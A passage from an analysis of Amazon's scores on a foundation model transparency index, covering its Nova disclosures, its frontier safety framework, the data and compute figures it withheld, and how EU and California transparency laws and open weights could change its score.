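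A business that has tested its product on one version of a model needs to know when that version will change. The omission mattered less at the time because Amazon had released a second version of only one Nova model, the video generator Nova Reel. Amazon may not have written a protocol for the Nova family yet, or it may still have been following the Titan practice without saying so. Even if it was, customers could not rely on a promise that Amazon no longer made publicly.

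Amazon earned the point for a change log, a record of what changed in each version. The scorers judged its only evidence, the Nova Reel update, insufficient, but they gave the point after finding a page in the Nova user guide that listed new features and improvements. All 13 companies earned this point, so it is weak evidence of progress at Amazon. The point for explaining how people can detect AI-generated content is also weak evidence, because Amazon earned it largely by stating that Nova Premier's text has no watermark.

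### More information about severe risks

Amazon's most substantial new disclosure is its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, nine months after the Index's second edition. It sets a threshold for each of the three frontier risks. A model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it could help a moderately skilled person find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon commits not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

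These descriptions are general and leave much to Amazon's judgement, such as how much help counts as material. Even so, outsiders can hold Amazon to them, and six of the 13 companies disclosed no thresholds. The same document earned Amazon two more points, for describing how it protects model weights from theft and how it oversees releases, so three of its 39 points depend on one publication.

Amazon probably did not write its framework because of the Index. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Amazon and other developers had promised governments they would publish thresholds like those in the framework, and the framework came out before the Index team asked companies for their 2025 reports. Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some companies to disclose more about the security of their weights, but Amazon could answer the question on that subject from a document it already had.

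Amazon's disclosure of its outside testers' names is a smaller gain. The earlier indicators already covered whether outsiders had evaluated a model's risks, and the 2025 edition added who those evaluators were and on what terms they worked. Besides the testers of harmful prompts and METR, Amazon named Deloitte, which assessed Nova Premier's knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the Gomes Group, which looked for weaknesses involving alternative names for chemicals. Only five companies, not including Google or Meta, disclosed whom they had contracted to evaluate risks.

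Amazon has also explained more about its training process since 2023, when it earned no upstream points. It described four stages for Nova Premier. The model first learned to predict the next token from a mixture of text and other media, then trained on examples of instructions and good responses. Amazon next trained a separate reward model to approximate human preferences, and finally adjusted Nova Premier to follow those preferences. These stages are standard, so a competitor could learn little from the description, but only about half of the companies gave one in 2025, fewer than in earlier editions.

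### The gaps that remained

In 2023, Amazon did not disclose the size of its training data, its training compute, its energy use or the pay of its data workers, and it withheld all four again for Nova Premier. The 2025 indicators for data size, compute and energy ask for only one significant figure, so a company that trained on 3.6 trillion tokens could report 4 trillion and earn the point. Five companies disclosed the size of their data, but only IBM and Writer disclosed training compute.

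Stanford CRFM (2024) found that 96 of the 100 indicators in the second edition were each satisfied by at least one company, and 89 by more than one. Few indicators were therefore impossible for a company to satisfy, although a small developer may have less to lose than Amazon by disclosing the information.

Amazon's upstream score rose from three points in 2024 to six in 2025, partly because of new questions. One point was for explaining the purpose of synthetic data, which earlier editions hardly covered, and another was for listing the ways Amazon acquires data, such as licensing and crawling. In 2024, Amazon earned nothing on the licensing question because it named its sources only by type, but an equally general answer was enough for the new question about methods. Amazon also earned a point for naming its computing provider, which is easy for a cloud company, and all six established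 technology firms in the 2025 edition earned that point.

Amazon said that it writes guidelines to train its data annotators, but it did not publish them. It also did not disclose the workers' pay, locations or protections. A single point covers all three, and Amazon could have earned it by stating that it did not know them. That answer would be more plausible from a company that hires through contractors than from one that employs the workers directly.

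Amazon also continued to withhold usage by country, telling the team only that it does not disclose such statistics. It could have offered a partial explanation. It told the team that Nova's developers receive usage data only from nova.amazon.com, not from Bedrock, and the website's terms restrict it to the United States. But Amazon's cloud division bills Bedrock customers, so the company as a whole presumably knows much more about usage than the model's developers do.

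### How the Index influenced Amazon's answers

The Index clearly influenced the form of Amazon's 2025 report. The Index team gave companies a sample answer for every indicator for the first time, and Wan and colleagues credit these samples with making disclosures more uniform. Amazon followed some of them closely. Its answer on capabilities begins with the same words as the sample, "We focus on the following capabilities during post-training", and then lists six, including code generation, video understanding and calling other software. Its statement that it does not coordinate evaluations with governments is nearly identical to the corresponding sample.

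An answer that copies a sentence can still be informative. Customers can now read in one place what Amazon trained Nova Premier to do well, even if some of this was already public. The Index's effect on what Amazon disclosed is clearest in the details the company added during scoring, such as the private beta and the payments to outside evaluators. Most other changes could just as well have come from the move from Titan to Nova, which required new documentation anyway.

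European regulation is a less likely cause of what Amazon disclosed in that edition. The companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the EU's legal term for models much like foundation models. Wan and colleagues believe the Code did not affect the amount of transparency they measured. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also among the 13 independent experts who wrote the Code.

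### Nova 2 and the EU's training summary

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and penalties for breaking them on August 2, 2026. Amazon signed the Code of Practice in full, which means it will use the Code to show that it complies. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing the information they document for regulators, but does not require it. The Act itself requires developers, whether or not they signed the Code, to publish one document, a summary of the model's training data.

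Nova Premier came out in April 2025, and the Act gives developers of models already on the EU market until August 2, 2027 to comply. Amazon released Nova 2 on December 2, 2025, too late for that extension. If Amazon offered Nova 2 in the EU at launch, it had to publish a summary then. AI Accountability Lab's *Amazon Nova 2*, an entry in a review of these summaries, reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin could not find one. It lists Nova 2 as a new model, not a fine-tuned version of an older one. The researchers may have missed a summary, or Amazon may have published one after they looked, so their finding does not establish that Amazon broke the law.

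A proper summary would fill several gaps in Amazon's answers to the Index, because the team aligned its 2025 questions with the EU's template. The table compares the kinds of data the AI Accountability Lab looks for in a summary with what Amazon disclosed about Nova Premier.

| Part of the summary | Amazon's 2025 answer to the Index |
|---|---|
| Public data sources | Open source datasets, none of them named |
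| Private data sources | An agreement with the *New York Times*, with no full list of licensed sources |
| Crawled data | Crawling confirmed, but no crawler name or way for websites to opt out |
| User data | Sources not disclosed |
| Synthetic data | Adversarial prompts generated with Amazon's own unnamed models |
| Data processing | Filtering, removal of duplicates and enrichment, with only some of the reasons |

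Even a complete summary would not earn every related point. The EU template lets a developer report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, but the Index requires a specific figure. The Act also requires developers to document training compute and energy use, but they must share this only with regulators, on request. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise scores in future editions, but that depends on companies publishing them, and there was none for Nova 2.

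### California's two laws

Two California laws, both in force since January 1, 2026, cover some of the same subjects. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, as Titan Text, Nova Premier and Nova 2 were. Developers must describe their datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and collection dates, and state whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal information. Amazon's answers to the Index would not have met these requirements because they omitted the size and collection dates.

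Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Amazon's revenue is far above that, but because the company withholds its training compute, outsiders cannot tell from its disclosures whether Nova Premier exceeds the compute threshold.

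If the law covers an Amazon model, Amazon must publish a safety framework, which it has already done. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The detailed risk results for Nova Premier came out a little over two months after its launch. The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Amazon told the Index team in 2025 that it had made no public disclosures about protecting whistleblowers, so the law could change its practice here too.

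### What open weights would add

The Index has not scored Amazon since December 2025. In 2026 the company released Ergo, a model with open weights, unlike Titan Text and Nova Premier. Under the 2025 rules, a company earns the point for open weights if the public can download them for free. It may exclude some countries as long as it is clear about the restrictions.

Open weights also make it much easier to earn the points for size and architecture. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, and a configuration file that lets outsiders rebuild the model satisfies the indicator for detailed architecture. In 2025, all five companies with open flagship models earned the points for basic properties and detailed architecture, and no company with a closed flagship earned the one for detailed architecture. With these two points and the one for open weights, Amazon would have scored 42 instead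 of 39, just ahead of Google. But Amazon would earn these points only if it chose the open model as its flagship, and it could choose a Nova model again.

An open release would not necessarily reveal anything about the training data. Of the five companies with open flagship models, IBM earned all five points for data properties, and none of the other four earned more than one. The EU law that requires developers to publish a training summary also applies to open models, so for Ergo it could reveal facts that the weights alone do not.
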